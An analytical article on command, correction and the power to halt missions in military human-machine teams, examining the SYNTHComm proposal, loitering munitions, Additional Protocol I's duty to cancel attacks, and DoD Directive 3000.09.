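# Command structures for human-machine teams in lethal operations: diagnostics, correction and the power to halt a mission

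## Who commands what in a human-machine team?

A human-machine team, in military usage, is a group in which people and machines share the work of an operation and each adjusts to what the other does. Armed forces already use such teams for tasks that end in lethal force. Software sorts sensor data and picks out possible targets, people assess them and choose one, and a guided weapon flies itself to it. In some systems the software also chooses the target. Military lawyers and engineers have long disputed how much of this work a commander can hand to machines and still be in command. Proposals such as SYNTHComm, the "synthesized command" model of Elise Annett and James Giordano at the US National Defense University, treat this as a problem of organisation, in which the people in charge should be able to see why a system acts, learn of its errors early and stop it. The requirements for this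 depend on what commanders do and which stages of an attack involve machines.

### Command and control

Command and control are distinct, though soldiers speak of them together. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's basic doctrine on the subject, defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Command carries responsibility and is held by an individual rather than a headquarters. Control is the regulation of forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intends. It consists of direction, feedback, information and communication; the commander issues orders, receives reports and adjusts. An officer who has lost radio contact with a platoon still commands it and will still answer for what it does, but for the moment has little control over it.

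Machines can take over much of the work of control. Sensors supply feedback, networks carry it, and software compares reports faster than a staff can. Command is harder to hand over. Under Army doctrine, commanders may delegate authority but never responsibility. The subordinate who receives the authority answers to the commander for its use, so the subordinate must be someone who can be held accountable.

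In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson, two US officers who taught law at the Naval War College, compare an autonomous system to a platoon of Marines. The commander states the mission and its goals, and both platoon and machine have some freedom in how they carry it out, within limits that others have set. The comparison fairly describes control but leaves out much of what command requires of a platoon. The Army expects subordinates to notice when their orders no longer fit the situation and to depart from them in keeping with the commander's intent. A machine can do this only as far as its designers foresaw the change, and nobody can hold it to account afterwards. Cherry and Johnson do not claim otherwise, and they place the legal duties in an attack on commanders and operators, never on the weapon. The International Committee of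 the Red Cross (ICRC) disagrees with them about whether existing law is enough, but its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) rests on the same premise that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement.

The machine does affect human judgement, though. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) defines teaming as a process in which feedback between human and machine changes the behaviour of both. In its example, an operator sends an uncrewed aircraft into contested airspace under set rules of engagement (orders on when forces may fight and whom). The rules limit what the aircraft does, but the aircraft classifies targets by itself, and this changes what the operator decides next. An artillery piece gives its crew no such feedback, so they can predict fairly well what it will do. The commander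 of a human-machine team answers for a decision that a machine has partly shaped, which is why the machine's inner workings are a concern of command.

### In the loop, on the loop

Machines now take part in four stages of an attack: sensing, recommending targets, guiding the weapon, and engagement, which is the use of the weapon against a target. The role left to people is usually described by their place relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system can engage by itself while a person watches and may intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves engagements or watches to intervene. Cherry and Johnson give a civilian parallel for each: a car's collision warning, which waits for the driver to act; a surgical robot that works under a surgeon's supervision; and a robot vacuum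 cleaner.

The label "human in the loop" means that a person chose the target, but not necessarily that anyone can still change the outcome. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy treats "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, because a person picked the target. That person may have no way to call the missile back after launch, whereas a weapon with a human only on the loop may allow a halt until seconds before impact.

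Differing definitions of autonomous weapons add to the confusion. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons with a human on the loop, since the supervisor's input is optional. Cherry and Johnson recount that China proposed a far narrower definition at UN talks in 2018. Its list of characteristics included the impossibility of termination, so any weapon with a working off switch would fall outside the category. Cherry and Johnson think this sets the bar far too low, and they seem right, since the definition would exclude nearly every system an army would want to buy.

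It helps to ask who controls each function rather than the whole system. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by their autonomy in selecting targets and applying force to them; autonomous navigation, or locking on to a target that someone has already defined, does not make a weapon autonomous. The features of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a weapon that circles in the air before it strikes) from the US company AeroVironment, include automatic target recognition, a target lock-on and a "wave-off" that lets the operator break off an attack, according to Janes' *Switchblade 600 loitering missile to equip US Naval Special Warfare craft*. The machine thus does part of the recognition and tracking, while the operator controls cancellation.

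The division can also shift while the hardware stays the same. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) gives the example of the American Patriot air defence missile. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target and the operator, who is in the loop, engages it. Switching to "auto-fire" mode lets the system engage the target independently and moves the operator onto the loop.

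### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a surveillance drone passes over a truck that carries a rocket launcher. US forces handle such a target of opportunity in a sequence that Cherry and Johnson lay out as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Targets known beforehand go through a longer planning cycle, and units then use the short sequence to check that the earlier decisions still hold. In plainer terms, and with the flight of the weapon spelled out, the steps are these:

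1. Find. Sensors pick up the truck, and software may do the first sorting. A person can point the sensor elsewhere or discard the detection.
2. Identify. Analysts or a recognition program establish what the object is and where it is, and follow it as it moves. Correction is cheap here. Someone can ask for a second look from another angle and change the label from launcher to crane.
3. Decide. The staff checks that the truck is a lawful military target, matches a weapon to it and estimates the harm to civilians nearby. The commander approves the attack, changes it or refuses. This is the approval that "in the loop" refers to.
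4. Launch. The order goes to the crew, who fire. Up to this moment a halt costs only the opportunity.
5. Guide. The weapon travels to the target. Depending on its type, a person may be able to give it a new aim point (a correction), call it off (a halt) or do no more than watch.
6. Impact. The people involved can only assess the result and decide whether to attack again.

The commander's role continues after the third step. Cherry and Johnson write that if new information about civilians arrives during the attack, the commander must weigh the expected harm again and suspend or cancel the attack if it has become disproportionate. That duty has practical force only while someone can still halt the attack.

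### The point of no return

The point of no return is the last moment at which a halt can still prevent the effect of an attack. With an ordinary gun, it comes when the round leaves the barrel, however long the round then flies. After that, a halt can only stop further rounds from being fired. The same limit applies to gun-based close-in weapon systems, the automatic defences that ships use against incoming missiles. The supervisor can suspend firing, as the ICRC notes, but cannot recall rounds already in the air.

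A fire-and-forget missile corrects its own course to the target, but if it cannot receive new orders, no one can call it off after launch. In that respect it is like a gun. An operator who guides a missile by wire or laser can steer it away during flight. The warhead will still land somewhere, so how much harm this prevents depends on whether the missile can reach empty ground.

Loitering munitions move the point of no return much later. They can stay in the air for an extended time before striking, which gives the person who controls them time to decide when and what to strike. *Loitering Munitions* (Center for the Study of the Drone, 2017) treats this as their defining characteristic. The Switchblade's camera shows its operator the attack as it happens, and the operator can call off the strike if the situation changes, according to Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades,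 the attack drones the US gave Ukraine*. AeroVironment, the manufacturer, claims on its *Switchblade 600* product page that operators can abort "at any time" and then attack the same target again or a different one. This cannot be true up to the moment of impact, because the operator has to notice the problem and react, the signal has to arrive, and a diving munition needs room to pull up. The point of no return therefore lies somewhere in the final dive, and its exact place depends on the munition's speed, the delay in the link and human reaction time.

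All this assumes a communications link to the weapon. DefenseMirror's *Precision in the Skies* contrasts two Israeli munitions, each able to fly for about nine hours. A human can supervise the Harop remotely and order it to abort. The Harpy searches an area for targets, locates them by their radio frequency and carries out the strike autonomously. If a munition like the Harpy cannot receive an abort order, no one can call it off after launch, even though it may not find a target for hours.

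The person with the power to halt may also change during the flight. In July 2025 AeroVironment and General Atomics launched two Switchblade 600s, one with a live warhead and one with an inert one, from a large MQ-9A drone at the US Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Both struck their targets. It was the first launch of this munition from an uncrewed aircraft, according to ASDNews' *GA-ASI and AeroVironment Complete First-Ever Air Launch of Switchblade 600* (2025). After launch, an operator in the drone's ground station passed control to a user closer to the area of operations, according to SMG Conferences' *MQ-9A Reaper successfully launches Switchblade 600 loitering munition for the first time*. This was a demonstration on a range, but if a first crew learns after such a handover that the target is wrong, it must warn whoever now has the controls because it can no longer halt the munition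 itself.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Many of the military AI systems in the news are decision-support systems rather than weapons. They filter information, make forecasts or recommend actions to people, and some recommend targets. The reported uses that Blanchard and Bruun describe include software that draws up target lists by comparing people's patterns of behaviour with those of existing suspects, and an Israeli system that uses mobile phone data to alert its operators when a chosen target is at a given location. Such tools can be used at almost any stage of an operation, from planning to damage assessment, whereas an autonomous weapon works only at the execution stage.

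An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one will strike it unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safeguards for autonomous weapons must restrain the weapon, either by limiting its targets, area and duration or by providing a way to stop it in operation. Safeguards for decision-support systems, they conclude, depend on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

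Halting a decision-support system therefore differs from halting an autonomous weapon. Switching off a decision-support system stops new recommendations but not attacks that commanders have already approved from its list. To stop those, someone must first work out which approvals rested on the faulty output, and the order to halt must then go down the ordinary chain of command to each crew. To halt an autonomous weapon, the order must reach the weapon itself, or a limit built into it beforehand must take effect. If nobody approves a recommendation, no attack follows, whereas an autonomous weapon goes on to strike if its supervisor hesitates.

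In practice, the first of these protections can weaken. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn the user into a passive approver. A decision-support system with such a user behaves much like an autonomous weapon, even though a person is formally in the loop.

An autonomous weapon selects its own target after a person has decided to activate it, whereas with the rocket launcher, people found and identified the target before anyone decided to attack. The user of an autonomous weapon probably will not know what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC therefore argues that the attack begins at activation, and that users must judge at that moment every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and period in which it is active.

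Current practice keeps human supervision manageable. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons are used against missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC also reports that armed forces are investing in swarms, AI for targeting and offensive weapons for a wider range of targets. Those uses would give the supervisor more to judge, often in less time and over links that an enemy is trying to cut. It is unclear whether a person could understand, correct and stop such a system in the time available.

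## What does the synthesized command proposal ask for?

Annett and Giordano proposed SYNTHComm in a series of short essays, most of them published through the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) at the National Defense University. They write in their own names, not for the US government, so no armed force has to follow the model. They also changed it considerably. In September 2025 they required a person to approve every engagement, but by May 2026 they doubted that such approval was worth much.

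### The first version

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, judge autonomy function by function, as the ICRC does. They argue that anyone who uses the word "autonomy" should specify which functions run by themselves, within what limits, and how those limits will work in practice. They consider Directive 3000.09 necessary but insufficient given how far AI has advanced, and they want the Pentagon to revise it every two or three years.

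Under the proposal, a machine's freedom depends on the function it performs. Software that gathers intelligence or classifies sensor data may have some latitude, but a person must evaluate the case and approve both designating a target and engaging it. The stated reason is that present systems cannot accurately interpret intent or assign moral weight to the consequences they project. For the truck with the rocket launcher, software may find and label the vehicle unaided, but a person must agree that it is a target and must also approve the attack.

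Annett and Giordano also call for performance standards, correction mechanisms and an oversight scheme, because a person's approval means little if they cannot tell what the machine has done or cannot change it.

The performance standards call for real-time diagnostics, transparent decision paths and close monitoring. Diagnostics report the system's state while it runs, such as a camera icing over. A decision path shows, in a form a person can inspect, how the system got from sensor data through inference to a recommendation. For the truck, it might show which features of the image led to the label "launcher", and how old the image was. Annett and Giordano also want measurements of how precise the system's inferences are, how quickly it responds, and how well it adapts to changing situations and recovers from faults. They argue that a commander can only watch the system unless there is a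 record that someone can audit.

The proposal asks for four correction mechanisms. Predictive error detection warns of an error before it takes effect. Automatic reconfiguration lets the system change its own set-up, for example by switching from an iced-over camera to radar. Intervention protocols set out who may step in and how, and mission cutoffs end the mission. Every anomaly in the system's logic, its reading of the sensors or its behaviour must also produce a signal that a person can recognise, early and conspicuous enough to allow "response before consequence".

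That last phrase can be made into a test, although Annett and Giordano do not do so themselves. A response comes before the consequence only if

time to detect + time to understand and decide + time to transmit and carry out the order < time left until the point of no return.

Suppose a munition will pass its point of no return in 20 seconds. If the operator needs 12 seconds to understand a warning and decide, and the order takes 3 seconds to arrive and divert the munition, the system has less than 5 seconds to detect a problem. The proposal's demand for a signal at *every* anomaly could make this harder, because an operator who must sort through a dozen trivial alerts will use up the 12 seconds. Some errors also involve no anomaly, since a recognition program that mistakes a crane for a launcher with high confidence may be working exactly as designed.

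The proposal divides oversight among three groups. System architects encode the basic logic. Operational commanders set the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries. Field supervisors stay in contact with the system in real time and can override its recommendations or halt a sequence that departs from lawful and ethical conduct. This division is sensible because each group can do something the others can't. Supervisors have no time to repair a classifier during an attack, and architects won't be there to see the particular truck it has to classify.

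Annett and Giordano do not say who takes precedence when the commander, the supervisor and the architect disagree. A supervisor might halt an attack that the commander still wants, or the commander might set parameters that the architect's built-in limits do not allow. Army doctrine would settle the first case in the commander's favour, but it may not settle the second, because the architect may work for a contractor outside the chain of command. Annett and Giordano write that responsibility persists at every level and that the chain of accountability must operate without failure at the point of engagement. An engineer could not build to that standard, because no chain of sensors, radios and people works without failure. A usable requirement would state how often the chain may fail and what happens when it does.

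The last element is a continuous archive of what the system did, how it reached its decisions and what the operators entered. Investigators, lawyers and trainers would use it after the event. It would also show whether a supervisor had looked at the decision path before approving.

### The reply on delay

Annett and Giordano concede that human involvement may cause some delay, but argue that the delay allows more accurate discernment. This is their answer to the objection that a machine loses much of its military value if it has to wait for people. They argue that only human reasoning can assess proportionality (whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain), the risk of collateral damage and the legal status of a target, and that an operation's legitimacy depends on a person having made these assessments.

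Two months later, Annett and Giordano (2025) added a second argument, about escalation, in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*. The paper responds to an article by Yasmeen Ahmad in the technology magazine InfoWorld, which recommended that companies rebuild their databases around AI agents, systems that interpret a goal, plan steps and act on them with tools. Annett and Giordano reply that human commanders are valuable partly because they can adjust the pace. Systems built for speed can fall into cycles of action and reaction that people can no longer follow, especially when the enemy has such systems too. By this argument, delay is useful even if the commander notices nothing new, because it gives both sides time to stop.

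Both arguments hold for the truck as long as it stays parked, because taking another minute to look does little harm and may save a crane driver's life. They do not hold for a missile that will hit a ship in fifteen seconds, because a judgement that takes twenty seconds comes too late. In the many cases between these two, the value of waiting depends on how long the person needs, and Annett and Giordano offer no figures for that. The discernment argument also assumes that the person has enough information to make a judgement. If the operator sees only what the software selects for display, looking longer at the same screen may increase their confidence without giving them any new information.

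In the same essay they acknowledge that transparency has limits. A decision path may show which data most influenced a recommendation, but not why the action should be taken, which a commander has to justify. Explainability is therefore necessary but not sufficient. *Controlling Command*, a later abstract (Giordano and Annett, 2026), is less careful. It proposes that systems which give clear, explainable reasons for their actions "should be authorized for combat use". Taken literally, this would authorize a weapon that makes mistakes, as long as it explains them clearly, so the stricter position of November 2025 is better.

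The proposal also introduces the phrase "insubordination by algorithm" for behaviour that nobody programmed or foresaw and that exceeds the commander's intent. The phrase is misleading, because insubordination means understanding an order and refusing it. A program that does something unforeseen may just have met a situation that its designers did not test, and discipline would not fix that.

### Choices that narrow before anyone decides

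By early 2026 the authors had turned to an earlier point in the process. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) summarises an essay in which they call military AI systems "epistemic actors", because these systems determine which data count and which options reach the commander. In April, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) described more fully how software that at first only gathers data comes to rank and filter it too, so that people choose among whatever is left. As the software proves fast and consistent, they question it less.

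Suppose software sorts forty vehicles and shows the commander three, with a truck at the top. She can refuse the truck, but she does not see the other thirty-seven vehicles or why the software rated a similar truck as harmless, so her approval is only a small part of the decision. Annett and Giordano warn that reports of the strike's effects may then pass through the same data systems that informed the decision. A destroyed crane could be recorded as a destroyed launcher, which would make the next recommendation look more reliable.

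They admit that the remedy has a drawback, since checking the software against the world uses up time the software was supposed to save. Commanders under pressure will be tempted to skip it. The essay also claims that Directive 3000.09 mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems, which is true only if "involvement" includes designing and authorising them. According to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), Pentagon policy has never required a human in the loop.

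### Five levels of autonomy

Annett and Giordano (2026) proposed a remedy within a week, in the second part of *Losing the Loop*. They define meaningful human involvement as the sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's outputs, "at the point of decision or through upstream design authority". Because of the "or", a person who wrote the limits a year earlier and is asleep during the attack could satisfy the definition.

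They then set out five levels of autonomy and pair each with a human role, a typical risk and a required form of engagement (meaning attention and participation, not the use of a weapon). At the lowest level, software assists a person who makes the decision. That person may trust the data too much, and so must actively interpret and validate the software's output. At the third level, software carries out limited tasks under supervision. People tend to slide into passive monitoring, so Annett and Giordano require structured points of intervention and enforced reviews. The fourth level covers systems that select and execute actions on their own within a defined set of missions. Humans exercise authority through design and authorisation, and ethical constraints and lines of accountability built in beforehand replace a supervisor's review. At the fifth and highest level, the safeguards are institutional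 control, validation before deployment, and limits in doctrine.

The Harpy munition seems to belong at the fourth level. The Patriot missile system in auto-fire mode is harder to place because its operator can still intervene, as at the third level, but the system engages targets independently, as at the fourth. The choice matters because the third level requires enforced human review during operation and the fourth does not. Someone would have to define the boundary between the two levels before a procurement office could use the scheme.

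To make the scheme work in practice, the proposal calls for transparent outputs, auditable logs of decisions, and mandatory checkpoints with a human in the loop "at defined escalation thresholds". The checkpoints are the most concrete of the three. They would restore some of the friction that Annett and Giordano say once forced commanders to pause and that AI removes. Annett and Giordano don't define any thresholds, so examples can only be guesses, but one might be the first use of live weapons, a move into a populated area or an estimate of civilian deaths above some number.

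Annett and Giordano also make autonomy adjustable. High-risk situations require deeper human involvement, while urgent operations can use more autonomy, with safeguards. Both rules are reasonable, but they conflict in the cases that cause most concern. An attack on a fleeting target in a town is both high-risk and urgent, so the first rule requires more human involvement while the second permits less. Annett and Giordano do not specify which rule prevails. For lethal force the first presumably should, in which case the military must accept that some targets will escape.

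### Authority moves into the software

*Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion piece published in Breaking Defense in May, argues that relying on human approval before a machine uses lethal force is the obvious approach but the wrong one. By the time a person is asked to approve a particular strike, it argues, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave little to choose. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. The article instead proposes building the commander's intent into the software in advance, as constraints and weights that operate throughout the mission.

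To describe this they borrow from the mathematics of signals. An engineer can break a piece of music down into low and high notes and record how strong each one is; the result is a spectrum. Annett and Giordano treat an agent's behaviour in the same way and call its spectrum A(f), where f is frequency. Low frequencies stand for what changes slowly, such as the commander's intent, policy and long-term objectives. High frequencies stand for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), determines how strongly each kind of behaviour comes through, much as the sliders on a stereo turn the bass up or the treble down. Applying W(f) to A(f) yields the governed behaviour, S(f). If "applying" has its usual meaning for filters, that is

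S(f) = W(f) × A(f).

Suppose a drone watching a road has a slow component of behaviour, keeping to its assigned area, and a fast one, breaking off to follow a new vehicle, each with a strength of 1. With a weight of 1 on the slow component and 0.2 on the fast one, the drone stays in its area and rarely follows anything. If the commander raises the fast component's weight to 0.8, the drone readily follows new vehicles. She has changed its conduct without approving or forbidding any single move. This is what Annett and Giordano mean by describing authority as a continuous property of the system.

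The weighting model suits patrolling better than killing. A drone can follow vehicles more or less often, but it either fires a missile or does not, so at some point the weights must become a yes or a no. The article contains no rule for that step. Speed of change also does not separate good conduct from bad. A wrong entry on a target list may stand for weeks, so a filter that preserves slow components would preserve the mistake. Breaking off an attack because a child has walked into view is a very fast reaction, and the same filter could damp it. Annett and Giordano do allow W(f) to amplify fast behaviour when the context calls for it, but then the software has to recognise the context, which is the judgement that the first version reserved for people.

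If the formula is a multiplication, it has a more basic limit. The filter, W(f), can strengthen or weaken what is already in the signal, A(f), but cannot add what is missing. If the agent has misunderstood the commander's intent, A(f) contains no correct intent for W(f) to preserve.

The article uses its symbols inconsistently. In the body text, S(f) is the system's realised behaviour, which is an output, and f is how fast that behaviour changes. In the figure caption, S(f) stands for supervisory constraints, which would be an input, and f is how much the operating conditions vary. These definitions describe two different systems. In the first, weights filter everything the agent does, and a cautious commander could hold down its fastest reactions. In the second, supervisor and agent share influence. According to the caption, influence passes from supervisor to agent as conditions become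 more dynamic, so the supervisor would have the least influence during the last seconds of an attack.

Annett and Giordano report that their group is now applying fuzzy logic to the model. Fuzzy logic lets a statement be true to a degree between 0 and 1, instead of only true or false. For example, "the risk to civilians is high" might be true to degree 0.7, and a rule could tighten the limits on the agent accordingly. This could help the model handle intermediate levels of risk and confidence. It does not suit prohibitions that allow no partial compliance, such as the one on attacking civilians, so those would have to remain hard limits alongside the weights.

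### Whether the versions fit together

The first and third versions look incompatible. The first, from September 2025, required a person to evaluate and approve every engagement. The third, *Synthesized Command & Control* (4 May 2026), proposes embedding intent "instead of requiring an automated process to halt at some crucial point" for human input. But a week earlier, on 27 April, Annett and Giordano, who wrote the third version, had proposed mandatory checkpoints, which are halts at crucial points for human input.

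A more charitable reading treats the versions as layers. Encoded limits would govern everything the system does, checkpoints would bring in a person when risk rises, and a person would still approve each engagement. The layers would even help one another, since an approval is worth more when the commander's own priorities have shaped the list of options. The wording leaves room for this reading. In May, Annett and Giordano object to a human making *only* the final decision, and in the abstract they write of not "relying on" episodic human intervention, which is weaker than abolishing it. The first version also included built-in boundaries, encoded priorities and weighted assessments.

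That would be a coherent model, and probably the best one to take from these texts, but Annett and Giordano do not state it. The May article names no field supervisor and does not list a power to halt the mission among SYNTHComm's parts. Humans still have influence through design, configuration and accountability. In the Army's terms, control moves into the software while command stays with an officer, who now exercises much of it before the mission begins.

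The change also weakens the reply on delay. In the first version, the delay for human judgement was justified because no algorithm could assess proportionality. In the third, the delay is a reason to avoid asking for human judgement. Annett and Giordano could answer that software following encoded limits only applies a judgement that a commander has already made. But the commander made it without seeing the truck, the street or the people in it, and whether limits set in advance can cover such facts is a separate dispute.

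### What a builder would still need

The essays do not give enough detail for a contractor to start work. They set no threshold for a checkpoint and no pass mark for any of the measurements in the first version, and they do not define "functionally immediate" intervention in seconds. Annett and Giordano claim in May that SYNTHComm defines a measurable "control surface" and becomes denser and more precise as autonomy grows, but they give no unit for measuring it. They also report no prototype, simulation or trial with operators.

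The first essay cited a paper on SYNTHComm as forthcoming in the HDIAC Journal, but an article with nearly the same title has since appeared in Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Research, in August 2026. According to INSS's summary, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *AI Versus AI*, propose a "dialectical" framework that combines human cognition with artificial intelligence and is meant to realign the ethics of using force. In a handbook chapter published in September, *SYNTHComm*, Annett and Giordano (2026) keep human intent, accountability and responsibility primary, while AI contributes speed, scale and adaptive inference. The chapter is closer in tone to the first version than to the third, but could be consistent with either.

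The most practical step is in *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026), which fits SYNTHComm into the Military Decision-Making Process and defines complementary roles within it. US Army staffs follow this process to turn a mission into a plan. Planning is a good place to begin because staffs have time to question the software's assumptions, but it is also the easier half of the problem. Roles in a planning staff do not determine how a warning reaches an operator during an attack, or how an order to halt reaches the munition.

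Researchers could first test those parts in simulation. They could plant faults in some simulated attacks and count how many of each kind, faulty and sound, operators halt before the point of no return, with and without SYNTHComm's signals. If the signals made no difference, or if operators began to halt sound attacks as often as faulty ones, the proposal would need changing.

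## What do law and military policy already require?

Some of what Annett and Giordano ask for is already required. The law of war requires attackers to call off an attack in certain circumstances, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires interfaces that operators understand, a way to deactivate functions, and limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate. Neither requires militaries to ensure that a person can halt every weapon until impact.

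### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The legal duty comes from Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the rocket launcher on the truck turns out to be a crane, the crew must cancel the attack. If it is a launcher but a school bus has stopped beside it, they may only need to suspend the attack until the bus has gone.

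The article's rules on planning apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but its rule on cancellation does not specify who must act. The ICRC's 1987 commentary applies that rule to planners and commanders, and above all to the people carrying out the attack, who are often the first to see that something is wrong. The UK took a narrower view when it ratified the protocol in 1998, declaring that the duty extends only to people with both the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. On that view, an analyst who recognises the crane on her screen but cannot give the crew orders has no duty to cancel.

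The protocol does not bind the United States, which signed but never ratified it. However, the ICRC regards a similar duty, to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack, as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

Lawyers disagree about what the duty demands once a weapon can no longer be recalled. On the narrow reading, the duty ends at that point, because nobody has to do the impossible. The British phrase "practical possibility" supports this reading. Gunners have never been able to call back a shell, and hardly anyone argues that this makes shells unlawful.

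The narrow reading is harder to defend for a munition that searches for hours without a link. Its user has no practical way to cancel the attack after launch, so the duty never takes effect. The user also has no picture of the target, so nothing can become apparent to them. This reading would let an army escape the duty by leaving the video link out of the design.

Other parts of Article 57 count against that. They require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to take all feasible precautions when choosing a weapon. Arguably, then, a force that expects the scene to change during the flight should use a recallable munition if it has one. This argument is strong when the target is on a busy street but weak when it is a warship on the open sea. It also concerns the choice among weapons a force already has, and doesn't clearly oblige anyone to build recallable ones. In 2021 the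 ICRC recommended new rules to ensure effective human supervision and timely intervention and deactivation, which suggests that it too thinks existing law doesn't plainly require them.

The duty to cancel an attack also depends on when the attack begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, in which case the duty lasts for the whole search. If it begins only when the weapon selects a target, the duty may not arise until a few seconds before impact. The reason to cancel must become apparent to a person, because the law places its duties on people. Suppose the munition's software registers a red cross on the truck's roof with 60 percent confidence while nobody is watching. Arguably nothing has yet become apparent in the legal sense, so whether the munition breaks off the attack depends on its designers.

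### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Several items on Annett and Giordano's list have counterparts in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It is an order to the department's own officials and forces, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The 2023 text was the first major update since 2012, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive.

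The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for instance one that clearly shows which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status, but this feedback need not include a decision path. A display can show that a munition has locked on and has nine minutes of fuel left without showing why the system misidentified a crane as a launcher. Another clause calls for technologies and data sources that are transparent, auditable and explainable, but only to "relevant personnel", who might be test engineers rather than the operator.

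Operators must also have clear procedures to activate and deactivate system functions. Deactivating a function does not always halt the mission, because switching off automatic target selection on a launcher does not stop a missile already in flight.

The Department of Defense's requirements for correction mostly concern the period between missions. Before the armed forces field a weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. They must also verify that a monitoring regime is in place to detect changes in the environment, the data or the way forces use the weapon. If an enemy starts towing dummy launchers around, for example, the people running the programme should notice, retrain the recognition software and test the new version, which would help in later attacks but not in one already in progress.

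The clause closest to a mission cutoff requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area, and within other relevant constraints, that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. For example, a commander might send a loitering munition to search an area ten kilometres on each side for thirty minutes. If the time runs out while the munition is still following a truck, it must break off or obtain operator input. If it has also lost contact with its operator, it must break off. The advantage of such a cutoff is that it works without a communications link or anyone watching.

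However, the cutoff depends on limits that someone set beforehand, whereas the duty in Article 57(2)(b) depends on what attackers learn about the target and the civilians near it. If the school bus stops beside the truck in the twelfth minute, inside the box, the munition is still within its time and area limits. The clause's "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" could cover the bus, but only if the commander had set a constraint about civilian vehicles and the munition could recognise one. Otherwise the munition could comply with the clause and still carry out an attack that a person watching would have had to suspend.

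The directive also applies the department's AI Ethical Principles of 2020 to AI in weapons. The "governable" principle requires that AI be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that the department be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the directive's broadest halt requirement, but it sets no time limit and does not specify whether a person or a run-time monitor disengages the system.

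Neither the Department of Defense directive nor the SYNTHComm essays give builders a pass mark. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and it expressly rules out reaching zero risk by never engaging targets. That exclusion is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires has no use, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable. Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

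Its scope has large gaps. It does not apply to mines (which have their own self-deactivation rules), munitions that an operator steers by wire or laser, or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion leaves out most decision-support software, including programs that draw up target lists. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close this gap by treating software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The House draft of the annual defence bill would instead require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The House's approach looks more practical, because target-list software does harm by misleading people, and a rule about time and area would do little to prevent that.

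### The missing human in the loop

The directive requires that a weapon's design allow the people who command and operate it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". This is looser than requiring a "human in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in the directive, although many people believe it sets that requirement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the standard calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person can meet it by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. A commander might therefore approve a munition's thirty-minute search for rocket launchers in an empty valley, and no one would have to see a launcher before the munition struck it.

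As Lawfare explains, the directive determines which systems need an extra review, and neither prohibits nor permits any specific type. But the belief that it bans autonomous weapons has also been common. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the text recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the department thought such weapons were forbidden, while advocacy groups suspected the department of hoarding killer robots.

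That review is the directive's main check on autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt if an operator supervises them, chiefly those that protect bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. Under the directive's definition, that operator must be able to intervene and terminate engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable. Having a working power to halt therefore exempts some weapons from the review, but officials can still approve a weapon that lacks one.

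The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the general design rules, so a weapon fielded without review should still have time limits and a usable interface, but senior officials may not check that it does.

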